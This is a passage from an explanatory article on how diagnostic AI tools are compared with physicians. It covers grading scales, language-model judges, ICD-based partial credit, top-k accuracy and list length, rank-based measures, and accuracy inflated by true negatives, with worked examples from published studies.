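Many researchers ask physicians to grade each answer instead. A common scale is the Bond score, which William Bond and colleagues introduced in 2012 to evaluate programs that generate differential diagnoses. A list scores 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis, 4 for something very close, 3 for something closely related that might have helped, 2 for something related but unlikely to help, and 0 if nothing on it is close. There is no score of 1. A list whose best entry is "bacterial endocarditis" would probably score 4 for the patient with the *Staphylococcus aureus* infection.

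An average Bond score can hide large differences between tools. A tool that lists the exact diagnosis for half its patients and nothing close for the others averages 2.5. A tool that never lists the right diagnosis, but scores 3 for half its patients and 2 for the rest, also averages 2.5. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the share of lists that reach a certain score, but they have to choose the cutoff.

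### The judge in Microsoft's benchmark

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly give the job to a language model. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, did this in Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, which is built on 304 CPC cases. A tool or physician starts with a short summary of the patient, asks questions and orders tests, and then commits to one final diagnosis. A judge, OpenAI's o3 model, compares that diagnosis with the published one. It can see the whole case file and follows a rubric that physicians wrote:

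| Score | What the answer must be like |
|---|---|
| 5 | The same as the reference, or more specific, with no wrong or unrelated additions |
| 4 | The right core disease, with a secondary detail missing or slightly wrong; the patient's care would stay largely the same |
| 3 | The right general category, but with a major error in cause, site or another critical detail, or with an unrelated diagnosis added |
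| 2 | Similar to the reference only in superficial ways |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap with the reference |

Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct. *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), the web page for the 2026 version of the benchmark, gives the same scale and cut-off.

Nori and colleagues use the two endocarditis phrases to explain why they needed a judge. In their view, physicians could use either phrase for the same condition and make identical treatment decisions, which would earn "bacterial endocarditis" a 4 or above. But doctors choose antibiotics partly by which bacterium they are treating, so a stricter grader could call the missing bacterium a critical detail and give a 3. The benchmark counts a 4 as a match but not a 3. If "bacterial endocarditis" were the reference instead, the more specific answer could score 5.

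To check the judge, Microsoft's own physicians independently graded 112 answers. Half came from the most accurate version of Microsoft's tool, which answered 56 cases held back for testing. The other half were physicians' answers to the same cases, one per case, chosen at random. The judge and the graders agreed on whether answers were correct with a kappa of 0.70 for the tool's answers and 0.87 for the physicians' answers. They disagreed on five answers, and the graders thought the judge had been too strict on four of them.

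The judge agreed with the graders on 53 of 56 answers from the tool (95%) and 54 of 56 from physicians (96%). These counts are inferred from the two kappas, which can both be reproduced only if three of the five disagreements were on the tool's answers and two were on the physicians'. Kappa was much lower for the tool's answers mostly because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. That expected agreement was higher for the tool because nearly nine in ten of its answers were correct.

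In a comparison, the direction of the judge's errors matters more than their number. If the judge was too strict on all three disputed tool answers, its two errors on the physicians' answers were in opposite directions and cancelled out. It then understated the tool's lead by three answers in 56, or about 5 percentage points. If the judge's one lenient decision instead favored the tool, it overstated the lead by one answer, or about 2 points. Either error is small compared with the tool's lead in the 2025 results, which was 80% to 20%. It is also small compared with the lead in the later study, where the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

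The same errors could reverse a closer result. Suppose a tool is right in 70 of 100 cases and physicians are right in 66. If a judge wrongly rejects a tenth of the tool's correct answers and none of the physicians', the published accuracy will be 63% for the tool and 66% for the physicians. The check on Microsoft's judge found three disagreements in 56 answers, which is compatible with a long-run rate of about 1% to 15%. That sample is too small to rule out such a reversal in other comparisons.

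A judge's errors could affect physicians and language models differently because they write differently. A physician in a hurry might type "endocarditis" and lose credit for a detail they knew. A language model tends to write more, so it is less likely to omit the detail and more likely to add something wrong. The version of Microsoft's tool in the main results also ran on o3, the same model as the judge. If o3 wrongly treats two diseases as equivalent, the tool may give one in place of the other and the judge may accept it. Human graders can catch such errors only among the 56 answers they checked.

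### Whether graders know who gave the answer

Human graders can be biased too. A physician who distrusts software might reject "bacterial endocarditis" from a tool but accept it from a colleague. Nori and colleagues do not report whether Microsoft's graders knew which answers came from the company's tool.

Researchers can reduce this bias by removing the labels and mixing the two sets of answers before grading. Style may still reveal the source, so it helps to put every answer in the same format, without explanations. To test the blinding, researchers can ask the graders afterwards to guess the source of each answer. If half the answers came from the tool and graders guess correctly far more than half the time, the blinding has failed. It also helps to have two people grade each answer separately and to settle the matching rule before either sees any answers. A rule chosen later can favor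 one side even if the graders don't know which answers came from the tool.

### Credit for related diagnoses

A yes-or-no rule gives every wrong answer the same score. For a patient with influenza, "viral upper respiratory infection" and "migraine" both score zero. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, propose giving partial credit according to how close the suggested diagnosis is to the correct one in ICD-10. They also object to using language models as judges because the criteria are often hidden and can change with the model or the prompt.

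H-DDx first converts each suggestion into a code. A program finds the 15 ICD-10 entries closest in meaning, and GPT-4o picks one. On 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand, this method chose the clinicians' code 93.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% without GPT-4o. Lim and colleagues' list of the remaining errors includes "transient fatigue", which was coded as heat fatigue, in a different chapter of ICD-10. This contradicts their reason for considering the errors harmless, which is that the codes were right one level up in the ICD-10 hierarchy.

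The score then uses the structure of ICD-10, which divides diseases into chapters, sections, categories and subcategories. Staphylococcal endocarditis is in the chapter on the circulatory system, the section on "other forms of heart disease", category I33 and subcategory I33.0. H-DDx adds all four levels to the code before comparing it with a suggestion. "Bacterial endocarditis" has the same four entries and gets full credit. "Acute pericarditis", an inflammation of the sac around the heart, shares only the chapter and section. Its precision is the share of its entries that are in the reference, and its recall is the share of the reference's entries that it includes. Both are two out of four, so the final score, which combines them, is 0.5.

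This example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that ICD-10 groups some diseases by organ and others by cause, and neither grouping reliably shows which mistakes would harm a patient. "Sepsis due to Staphylococcus aureus" is in the chapter on infectious diseases, so it shares no entries with the main code for endocarditis and scores zero. Pericarditis gets half credit, although doctors usually treat it with anti-inflammatory drugs. The sepsis suggestion would lead to better treatment, because doctors treat both it and endocarditis with long courses of intravenous antibiotics, and finding this bacterium in the blood is a reason to examine the heart valves.

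Lim and colleagues compared 22 language models on 730 synthetic patients, with each model suggesting five diagnoses per patient. The usual measure is whether the correct diagnosis is among the five. Scoring the models with H-DDx instead changed their ranking considerably. MediPhi, a small model trained on medical text, rose from 20th to 2nd, and Qwen3-235B fell from 8th to 18th. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first on both measures.

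These changes in rank make the differences between models look larger than they are. The models in 2nd and 20th place on H-DDx scored 0.353 and 0.319, so a small gain could move a model past many others. On the usual measure, 2nd and 20th place were further apart, at 84% and 67%.

H-DDx compares the tool's whole list with a reference list of plausible diagnoses, so its score doesn't show whether the tool found the patient's disease. For one patient with bronchiectasis, a lasting widening of the airways, GPT-4o listed the disease and scored 0.21, while MediPhi left it out and scored 0.57 because it listed bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer, which were all in the reference list. Lim and colleagues regard MediPhi's list as more coherent. It may well better reflect what a doctor should consider, but a doctor who relied on it would not have been reminded of bronchiectasis.

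The method is more useful for showing where models go wrong. The models scored about 60% when only the chapter had to match, about 40% by section, about 30% by category and 10 to 20% by subcategory. They often identified the right part of the body but not the disease. Knowing the part of the body may be enough to choose a specialist but is rarely enough to choose a treatment.

### Patients with several diagnoses

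When a patient has several true diagnoses, many studies count a suggestion as a match if it names any one of them. Chiu and colleagues did this, as did the Ada study in Rhode Island.

When patients have several diagnoses, the rule for counting matches can greatly change a tool's measured accuracy. Suppose every patient has three diagnoses and a tool has a 40% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It will find at least one for 78% of patients and all three for 6%. If researchers count each diagnosis separately, as the INTERNIST-1 team did, its accuracy is 40%.

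Accepting any of a patient's diagnoses also makes the sickest patients the easiest to diagnose correctly. For a patient with endocarditis, diabetes and high blood pressure, "diabetes" would count as correct even if the tool had missed the endocarditis, which can be fatal. Researchers can prevent this by specifying in advance the diagnosis that explains why the patient came in. Microsoft's rubric also discourages hedging, since "endocarditis and lung cancer" would score 3 for a patient who had only endocarditis.

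### Strict and lenient rules on the same answers

The next table applies four rules to five possible answers for the patient with staphylococcal endocarditis. The second rule follows Microsoft's rubric and treats the bacterium as a secondary detail when an answer omits it.

| Answer | Disease and bacterium must match | Rubric score of 4 or 5 | Same main ICD-10 code | Same ICD-10 chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
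| Staphylococcus aureus endocarditis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterial endocarditis | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Streptococcal endocarditis | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acute pericarditis | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sepsis due to Staphylococcus aureus | No | No | No | No |
| Accuracy | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

A lenient rule raises everyone's score, but not always by the same amount. Suppose a tool and a group of physicians each diagnose 100 patients, and graders use Microsoft's five-point scale. The tool gets 40 fives, 15 fours and 25 threes. The physicians get 30 fives, 30 fours and 10 threes. The lead then changes hands twice as the rule becomes more lenient:

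| Scores that count as correct | Tool | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 40% | 30% |
| 4 or 5 | 55% | 60% |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 80% | 70% |

The answers are the same whichever cut-off is used. In this example, the physicians often name the right disease but not every detail, while the tool tends to be either exactly right or wrong about something important. If researchers publish the number of answers at each grade, readers can see this pattern and apply a different cut-off.

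*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* reports that, in 150 synthetic primary care consultations, the tool Doctorina named the designated primary diagnosis in 82% of cases and physicians in 57%. Under a more lenient rule, which also accepted alternatives in the reference differential, the figures rose to 97.3% and 85%, and the tool's lead fell from 25 points to about 12. Physicians gained more because more of their answers matched an alternative rather than the primary diagnosis. However, the ratio of physicians' errors to the tool's rose from 2.4 under the strict rule to 5.6 under the lenient one, although the second ratio is imprecise because the tool made only four errors under that rule.

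## Top-k accuracy and the length of the list

Researchers use a matching rule to decide whether a single suggestion is correct. Because most tools return several suggestions, researchers also have to decide how far down the list a correct diagnosis still counts. If a tool gives ten suggestions for a patient with lupus and puts lupus seventh, it is right if all ten suggestions count but not if only the first does.

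Researchers usually report top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k suggestions. Let r be the position of the reference diagnosis in a list, with r infinite if the diagnosis is missing. Then:

top-k accuracy = (number of cases with r ≤ k) ÷ (number of cases)

A list with the right diagnosis in its first three places also has it in its first four, so top-k accuracy cannot fall as k grows. The rise from k to k + 1 is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is in place k + 1.

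Accuracy can rise steeply when the whole list counts instead of only the first diagnosis. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 CPC cases. The model put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases and somewhere on the list in 78.3%. With the same lists, the figure was 97.9% when the graders also accepted diagnoses that were very close or potentially helpful.

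Studies use different values of k. Among the studies that *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (2025) pooled, 19 reported top-1 accuracy, seven reported top-3 and seven reported top-5. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (2025) found that 21 of 30 studies used the frequency of correct diagnoses as their main measure and had no auxiliary measures.

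### What top-k accuracy ignores

Top-5 accuracy gives a tool the same credit whether it lists the right diagnosis first or fifth. It does not penalize wrong suggestions, so a list with the right diagnosis and four wrong ones scores the same as a list with only the right one. It also does not record how many suggestions the tool and the physicians each made. Developers can raise a tool's top-10 accuracy by having it always list ten diagnoses, because the extra guesses will sometimes be right by chance.

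*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (allenlimd, 2026), a critique that also appeared as a letter to *Science*, objects that the o1-preview study's instructions to the model set no limit on the length of the list, and that a correct diagnosis anywhere on it earned full credit. On 101 of the cases, the model's first suggestion was correct 66.3% of the time, and its first ten included the correct diagnosis 81.2% of the time. The critique attributes the 15-point difference to listing many diagnoses rather than to precise diagnosis.

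That is a fair description of the 15 points, but listing more diagnoses cannot be the only reason the model beat physicians, because Brodeur and colleagues report that it also had higher top-1 accuracy on those 101 cases. In the study, 67.1% of o1's lists for emergency patients at triage included the exact diagnosis or something very close. allenlimd misreports this as the share of patients for whom o1 put the correct diagnosis first.

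A tool can get a good top-k score even when the rest of its list is poor. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* reported in 2026 that language models can produce weak differentials and still do well on the final diagnosis.

### When one side writes a longer list

If a physician lists only three conditions, their top-10 accuracy is the same as their top-3 accuracy, because places four to ten are empty. In the next example, the physicians are more accurate than the tool at top-1, top-2 and top-3, but they list only three conditions and the tool lists ten.

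| Suggestions counted | Tool | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 40% | 45% |
| First three | 60% | 65% |
| First five | 70% | 65% |
| First ten | 80% | 65% |

A study that reported only top-10 accuracy would show the tool leading by 15 points. The physicians might have regained the lead if they had listed seven more diagnoses.

Among published comparisons, this may matter most in the evaluation of OpenMedicine AI, a diagnostic tool in which a fixed program directs language models. The preprint *Toward Accurate and Actionable Differential Diagnosis with Lean LLM Orchestration* (2025) compares it on 302 CPC cases with physicians and AMIE, a Google language model adapted for diagnosis.

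| | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in first ten | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMedicine AI | 46.0% | 79.1% | 33.1 points |
| AMIE | 32.5% | 68.9% | 36.4 points |
| Physicians | 15.6% | 20.9% | 5.3 points |

OpenMedicine AI leads the physicians by 30 points on first suggestions and by 58 points on the first ten. Differences in list length could explain some of the 28-point increase in the lead, but not the initial 30 points, since even the shortest list has a first suggestion.

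The preprint's abstract gives neither the source nor the length of the physicians' lists. The lists probably came from the AMIE trial in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, which also used 302 CPC cases and released its lists. In that trial, twenty internists had to name three to ten diagnoses per case. Without help they gave a median of six, while AMIE was instructed to give ten.

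However, lists of that length do not explain the physicians' top-10 accuracy of 20.9% in the preprint. In the AMIE trial, the same kind of unassisted list had the correct diagnosis first in 15.9% of cases, almost the same as in the preprint. But top-10 accuracy in the trial was 33.6% for the physicians and 59.1% for AMIE. If the preprint reused these lists, its scoring lowered the physicians' top-10 accuracy by nearly 13 points and raised AMIE's by nearly 10. A stricter or more lenient matching rule would have moved both in the same direction.

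Using only some of the lists wouldn't explain the preprint's 20.9% either. Two physicians diagnosed each case in the AMIE trial, one from each arm. Specialists found the exact diagnosis on 37% of the unassisted lists in one arm and 29% in the other, both well above 20.9%. The preprint may have counted only the first few suggestions from each physician, or its scoring may have missed some entries. Either would lower the top-10 figure without changing the top-1 figure. Until someone rescores the lists, the 30-point lead is a much safer estimate than the 58-point one.

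Another result in the preprint supports the smaller figure. The Capture@K measure counts a case as captured if any of the first K suggestions would properly lead a clinician to order the test that made the diagnosis, or the step just before it. With K set at 3, OpenMedicine AI captured 109 cases that the physicians missed, and they captured 15 that it missed, a difference of 94 cases, or 31 percentage points. If the physicians' lists did come from the AMIE trial, every list had at least three entries, so both sides had the same number of chances.

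Longer lists do not always widen the gap so much. In *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on 377 CPC cases and compared its results with those of the AMIE trial's physicians, this time with access to search engines. The model led by 36 points on first suggestions (60% to 24%) and by 39 points on the first ten (84% to 45%), although the two case sets were not identical. List length therefore explains little of language models' lead over physicians on CPC cases.

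### Making the lists comparable

The simplest remedy is to choose a k no larger than the number of diagnoses each side lists. Top-1 accuracy always qualifies, and top-3 accuracy qualifies if everyone has named three conditions. In the Rhode Island emergency department, for example, Ada matched the physicians only when its five suggestions were compared with their three.

Researchers can also cut each of the tool's lists to the length of the physician's list for the same case. Researchers did this in the AMIE trial and reported an accuracy of 59.4% for the shortened lists, compared with 59.1% for the full lists. Shortening a list cannot make it more accurate, so the two figures cannot come from the same scoring of the same lists, and comparing them does not show how much accuracy AMIE lost. The trial's results for each list length from one to ten better support the paper's conclusion that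 AMIE's ten suggestions gave it no advantage. AMIE was more accurate than the physicians at every length, including the first three places, which every physician had filled.

Shortening a tool's list of diagnoses before scoring it can be unfair to the tool. AMIE's instructions asked for ten diagnoses and told it to "try to cover many unique possibilities". A tool following such instructions might put an unusual disease third for variety, where it would have put a more likely one if asked for only three. It is better to ask the tool and the physicians for the same number of diagnoses.

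If a study requires five diagnoses, a physician who is confident after two must add three more, and may list conditions that they would never test for. The longer list is a better measure of what the physician can think of than of what the physician would do. Researchers who want to measure both can ask physicians to draw a line under the last diagnosis they would pursue.

The most informative plot shows accuracy against the number of suggestions, with one curve for the tool and one for the physicians. Readers can then look up the list length they care about, such as k = 1 for a single answer or k = 10 for a checklist. The physicians' curve will flatten where they stopped adding diagnoses, and readers could easily mistake this for the limit of the physicians' knowledge, so the plot should also show how many of the physicians' lists reached each length.

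### Measures that count rank and wrong suggestions

Several other measures use information that top-k accuracy discards. Suppose two tools diagnose the same 100 patients, each of whom has one disease. Tool A always gives three suggestions and Tool B always gives five. Both list the right disease for 80 patients, so both have a top-5 accuracy of 80%.

| Position of the right diagnosis | Tool A | Tool B |
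|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 20 |
| Second | 20 | 15 |
| Third | 10 | 15 |
| Fourth | – | 10 |
| Fifth | – | 20 |
| Not listed | 20 | 20 |

Precision is the share of a tool's suggestions that are correct. Tool A was correct in 80 of its 300 suggestions, a precision of 27%, and Tool B in 80 of its 500, a precision of 16%.

Mean reciprocal rank is the average of each case's score, 1 ÷ r, where r is the position of the right diagnosis in the list. A case scores 1 if the right diagnosis is first, 0.5 if it is second, 0.33 if it is third and zero if it is missing. Tool A's mean is (50 + 20 ÷ 2 + 10 ÷ 3) ÷ 100, or 0.63, and Tool B's is 0.39.

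Discounted gain reduces the credit more slowly. If each case has one right diagnosis, a list with that diagnosis in position r scores 1 ÷ log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third, 0.43 for fourth and 0.39 for fifth. The averages are 0.68 for Tool A and 0.49 for Tool B. If several diagnoses on a list are worth considering, researchers can give each a value, multiply it by the discount for its position and add up the results. They usually then divide the total by the score of a perfectly ordered list, so that the best possible result is 1.

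| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 50% | 20% |
| Precision | 27% | 16% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Discounted gain | 0.68 | 0.49 |

When each patient has one disease, a list of five diagnoses cannot have a precision above 20%, so precision depends heavily on the list's length even if the tool is excellent. Mean reciprocal rank penalizes moving the correct diagnosis from first place to second as much as moving it from second place off the list, which few doctors would accept. Discounted gain avoids this problem, but its logarithmic discount has no clinical basis.

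The two rank-based measures are also unaffected by anything listed below the right diagnosis. If Tool A added 40 wrong suggestions to the end of every list, neither score would change, but its precision would fall from 27% to 2%. A longer list can raise both scores but never lower them, so fair comparisons on these measures require lists of equal length, just as they do with top-k accuracy.

### The trial of Ada with medical students

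Knitza, Tascilar and colleagues (2021) published enough detail in *Accuracy and usability of a diagnostic decision support system* to apply these measures to real answers. They randomly assigned 102 medical students at a German university hospital to diagnose three written cases either alone or with Ada, the symptom checker from the Rhode Island study. Ada's developers had no part in the trial.

The patients had granulomatosis with polyangiitis (an inflammation of blood vessels), rheumatoid arthritis or lupus. The researchers removed the examination findings and laboratory results, leaving only the history. Students could list up to five diagnoses, and Ada could suggest up to five, each with a probability. The table shows how many of the 51 attempts at each case had the right diagnosis first, and how many had it anywhere on the list. Ada's results vary between attempts at the same case because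 the students entered different symptoms.

| | Students alone: first / listed | Ada: first / listed | Students with Ada: first / listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granulomatosis with polyangiitis | 19 / 21 | 15 / 22 | 24 / 28 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 45 / 49 | 26 / 50 | 43 / 51 |
| Lupus | 18 / 30 | 2 / 26 | 10 / 26 |
| All 153 attempts | 82 / 100 | 43 / 98 | 77 / 105 |

In the lupus case, Ada put the right diagnosis first in 4% of attempts and somewhere on its list in 51%. Over all three cases, the students working alone and Ada look about equally accurate if the right diagnosis counts anywhere on the list, at 65% and 64%. But the students' first suggestion was right almost twice as often as Ada's, at 54% against 28%.

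The choice of k also changes whether Ada or the unaided students did better in two of the cases. For granulomatosis with polyangiitis, the students were ahead at k = 1, 2 and 3, tied with Ada at 4 and behind it at 5. For rheumatoid arthritis, Ada caught up at 3 and went ahead at 4. Its lead was one attempt in each case, which could easily be chance, but a researcher looking for a favorable k could have found one.

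To reach that accuracy, Ada made 625 suggestions, about four per attempt, while the unaided students made 321, about two per attempt. Precision was therefore 16% for Ada and 31% for the students. Mean reciprocal rank, calculated from the published positions, was 0.42 for Ada and 0.59 for the students.

Ada's probabilities did not help users pick the right entry from the list. Ada assigned correct diagnoses a meaningfully higher average probability than incorrect ones only among its first-place suggestions in the vasculitis case. In many other positions, incorrect diagnoses had the higher average.

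Some students followed Ada's mistakes. When it put pneumonia first for the patient with vasculitis, five of nine students did the same. Six of 19 accepted Felty syndrome for the patient with rheumatoid arthritis, and six of 16 accepted fibromyalgia for the patient with lupus. No student in the other group put any of these first. (Felty syndrome is a rare complication of rheumatoid arthritis, so a lenient matching rule might have counted it as correct.) When Ada was right, students followed it in 41 of 43 attempts, though many would presumably have given those answers anyway.

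Overall, having Ada made no clear difference to whether students listed the right diagnosis. The odds ratio was 1.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 2.16, which is compatible with a useful benefit or a modest harm. Students with Ada listed the right diagnosis in five more attempts than students without it and put it first in five fewer. They also took about seven minutes longer per case. Afterwards, 61% of them could imagine using the tool in their work, compared with 90% of the students who had not tried it.

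Part of the problem was that the students left out symptoms. Ada's summary reports survive for 34 of the 51 students who used it. None of those 34 entered the first patient's sinusitis, ear infections or coughing of blood, and only 11 entered the facial rash typical of lupus. But Knitza and colleagues found no correlation between the share of symptoms a student entered and the position of the right diagnosis.

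The trial is weak evidence about Ada's accuracy in general. It had 153 attempts per group but only three patients, the participants were students, and the developers updated the app repeatedly during the trial. The trial is much stronger evidence that the choice of measure affects reported accuracy, because the whole difference between 64% and 28% comes from counting the same suggestions in two ways.

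### The case for a long list

A developer could reply that whether a tool ranks the correct diagnosis first is the wrong test. Physicians already have a first guess, and a reminder of a diagnosis they have missed is useful even if it is eighth on the list. On this view, a tool should list many diagnoses and let the physician choose.

The best early evidence for this is *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994). Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered the summaries into four commercial programs (Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR), and the experts made their own lists of reasonable diagnoses.

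The programs included the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. Only 19% to 37% of their suggestions were relevant on average, and they left out more than half of the diagnoses on the experts' original lists. Yet each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts considered relevant and had not thought of. The experts were specialists who had chosen the cases themselves, so this is a good result for a program used as a reminder.

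A tool earns no top-k credit for those additions unless one of them is the reference diagnosis, and it earns full credit for listing the reference diagnosis even when the physician already had it. For a tool meant as a reminder, a better measure would be how often it lists the right diagnosis when the physician has missed it. The 109 cases that OpenMedicine AI captured and the physicians missed are a rough count of such cases, although no physician in that comparison saw the tool's list and acted on it.

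Berner and colleagues concluded that physicians should use such programs only if they can identify the relevant information and ignore the rest. The argument for long lists assumes that physicians will recognize the right suggestion, rarely pursue the wrong ones, and lose little time reading them. In the Ada trial, 17 of 44 students put pneumonia, Felty syndrome or fibromyalgia first after the app had done so. Experienced physicians would probably resist wrong suggestions more often, but they also have less time to read.

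Pursuing wrong suggestions can be expensive. allenlimd describes a test plan that o1-preview wrote for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The plan listed four specialist consultations and more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, which would have been painful and unnecessary. Graders rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top score, because the scoring did not penalize unnecessary tests.

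Whether to add another suggestion depends on these burdens. Suppose a physician has missed the diagnosis, the next suggestion has a 1% chance of being right, and the physician would recognize the right diagnosis half the time. If the benefit of finding the disease is 100 times the burden of an unnecessary blood test, the expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × 100, or 0.5 blood tests. If the physician pursues one wrong suggestion in ten with a blood test, and reading the entry is a twentieth as burdensome as the test, the expected burden is about 0.15 blood tests, so the suggestion is worth adding.

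If the follow-up is instead a biopsy that costs 20 times as much as the blood test, the expected cost rises to about 2, four times the benefit. Suggestions further down the list are usually less likely to be right, but a biopsy to check them costs just as much. Even for a tool meant purely as a reminder, the list therefore has a best length, which is shorter when checking a suggestion requires a biopsy rather than a blood test.

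## Large disease lists, chance and averages

The number of diseases a tool chooses from affects its score as much as the number it suggests. Ten suggestions cover 1% of a list of 1,000 diseases but 20% of a list of 50. A long disease list can make a poor tool look almost perfect or a good one look mediocre, depending on how researchers calculate the score.

### Credit for diseases the patient does not have

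Researchers who turn each case into a series of yes-or-no questions, one per disease, sometimes report accuracy instead of specificity. The standard formula is:

accuracy = (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + TN + FP + FN)

True positives (TP) and false positives (FP) are the tool's right and wrong suggestions. True negatives (TN) are the diseases it rightly left out, and false negatives (FN) are the ones it missed.

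As with specificity, true negatives dominate accuracy when the disease list is long. A patient with one of 24 diseases does not have the other 23, so a tool that suggests nothing is right about 23 of the 24, or 95.8%. With 1,000 diseases, the same useless tool scores 99.9%. The next table compares it with other outputs for a patient who has one of 1,000 diseases.

| Tool's output | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Matthews coefficient |
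|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.9% | 50.0% | 0 (by convention) |
| The right diagnosis only | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| One wrong diagnosis | 99.8% | 49.9% | −0.001 |
| Ten diagnoses, including the right one | 99.1% | 99.5% | 0.31 |
| Ten wrong diagnoses | 98.9% | 49.5% | −0.003 |

An empty list scores higher on accuracy than a ten-item list that contains the right diagnosis. A ten-item list that includes the disease scores only 0.2 points higher than one that misses it.

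The other two measures give much less credit for true negatives. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it falls by half when the tool misses the patient's only disease. But it barely changes when the tool adds nine wrong suggestions. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the tool's yes-or-no answers and the true ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

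The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 if every answer is right, 0 if the answers are no better than chance and −1 if every answer is wrong. When true negatives vastly outnumber everything else, it is close to the square root of precision times sensitivity. The ten-item list with the right diagnosis has a precision of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 1, so it scores only 0.31. A tool designed to remind physicians of many possibilities will therefore score low even when it works as intended.

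A single yes-or-no question has the same problem if few patients have the condition. *RareLens* (2026) describes a system whose first module flags patients who may have a rare disease, and defines overall accuracy as the proportion of cases the module classifies correctly. In a clinic where 5% of patients had a rare disease, a module that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate.

### The ML-DDSS study

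*Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications* (Rodríguez-González, Torres-Niño and colleagues, 2012), a small study, shows how far accuracy and the Matthews coefficient can diverge on the same answers. It compared five physicians with ML-DDSS, a tool that could diagnose 24 diseases. "Multilevel" means that one disease can count as a finding of another, as laryngitis does for the common cold. The tool suggests a disease even if only one finding matches, so it tends to suggest many diseases and miss few.

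The tool's developers wrote 20 cases, and a physician checked them. One case describes a 50-year-old man with fatigue, vomiting, low blood pressure, low sodium, high potassium and a lack of cortisol and aldosterone, a textbook presentation of Addison's disease. Three physicians diagnosed each case. Each physician diagnosed 12 cases and could give as many diagnoses as they liked. The researchers checked that the physicians' diagnoses were among the tool's 24 diseases.

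Two referees then marked each diagnosis from the tool and the physicians as correct or incorrect. The main results count a diagnosis as correct only if both referees accepted it. Although the paper calls the physicians' diagnoses its gold standard, the referees' decisions determined the scores, so the tool could outscore the physicians.

| | ML-DDSS | Physicians' average | Range among physicians |
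|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 93.1% | 90.6–95.1% |
| Sensitivity | 97.9% | 70.4% | 66.7–77.4% |
| Specificity | 94.7% | 97.2% | 94.4–99.6% |
| Precision | 80.7% | 65.5% | 62.2–68.8% |
| Matthews coefficient, as published | 93.6% | 61.9% | 56.4–68.8% |

The tool's accuracy was almost the same as the best physician's and only two points above the physicians' average. But its sensitivity was 28 points above their average, and its Matthews coefficient was about 30 points above. The gap in accuracy was much smaller because both the tool and the physicians got credit for all the diseases they correctly left out.

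If each case had exactly one correct diagnosis, an empty list would have scored 95.8%, more than the tool or any of the physicians. But the referees could accept several diagnoses for a case, so the real figure was lower. The results for individual diseases imply that pneumonia was a correct answer in 6 of the 20 cases, and gastroenteritis and pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) in 4 each. On these three diseases, an empty list would have scored 70%, 80% and 80%, while the tool scored 95%, 95% and 90%.

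Two formulas in the paper are wrong. The paper first gives the correct formula for accuracy, then restates it in letters without the true negatives in the numerator. Its formula for the Matthews coefficient lacks the square root. For influenza, one physician had 3 true positives, 1 false positive, 1 false negative and 7 true negatives. The correct coefficient is 20 ÷ √1,024, or 0.625, but the printed formula gives 20 ÷ 1,024, or 0.02.

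The published value for this physician is 81.25%, which matches neither of these. It equals the correct coefficient plus 1, divided by 2. The tool's published values for gastroenteritis, pneumonia and pyelonephritis fit the same formula. The researchers evidently calculated the coefficient correctly and then converted it from a scale of −1 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 100%. On the new scale, a result no better than chance gets 50%, and every difference is half as large as on the usual scale.

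The study also widened the gap between the tool and the physicians by scoring an undefined coefficient as 0%. One physician had a single case of pyelonephritis and never suggested the disease, which makes the coefficient zero divided by zero. Researchers usually treat this as 0, or 50% on the converted scale, whereas 0% is the score for getting every answer wrong. The tool's scores varied too little across diseases to include any such zeros, so this choice could only have lowered the physicians' average.

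The 30-point gap is hard to interpret because one of these choices shrank it and the other widened it. The difference in sensitivity is better evidence that the tool found more of the accepted diagnoses, but the tool's developers wrote the cases, and it had only 24 diseases to choose from. The paper does not report whether the physicians knew which 24 were possible.

### What a list can score without the patient

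Top-k accuracy does not count true negatives, but a tool can still score above zero without using the patient's findings. If a tool picks k diseases at random from a list of N, and each patient has one disease on that list, it will include the right one in k/N of cases on average. With ten suggestions, that is 1% for a list of 1,000 diseases and 20% for a list of 50.

A tool can do much better than this by always naming the ten commonest diseases. Suppose that frequency falls as 1/rank, so that the second commonest disease is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. The share of patients with one of the top ten diseases is then:

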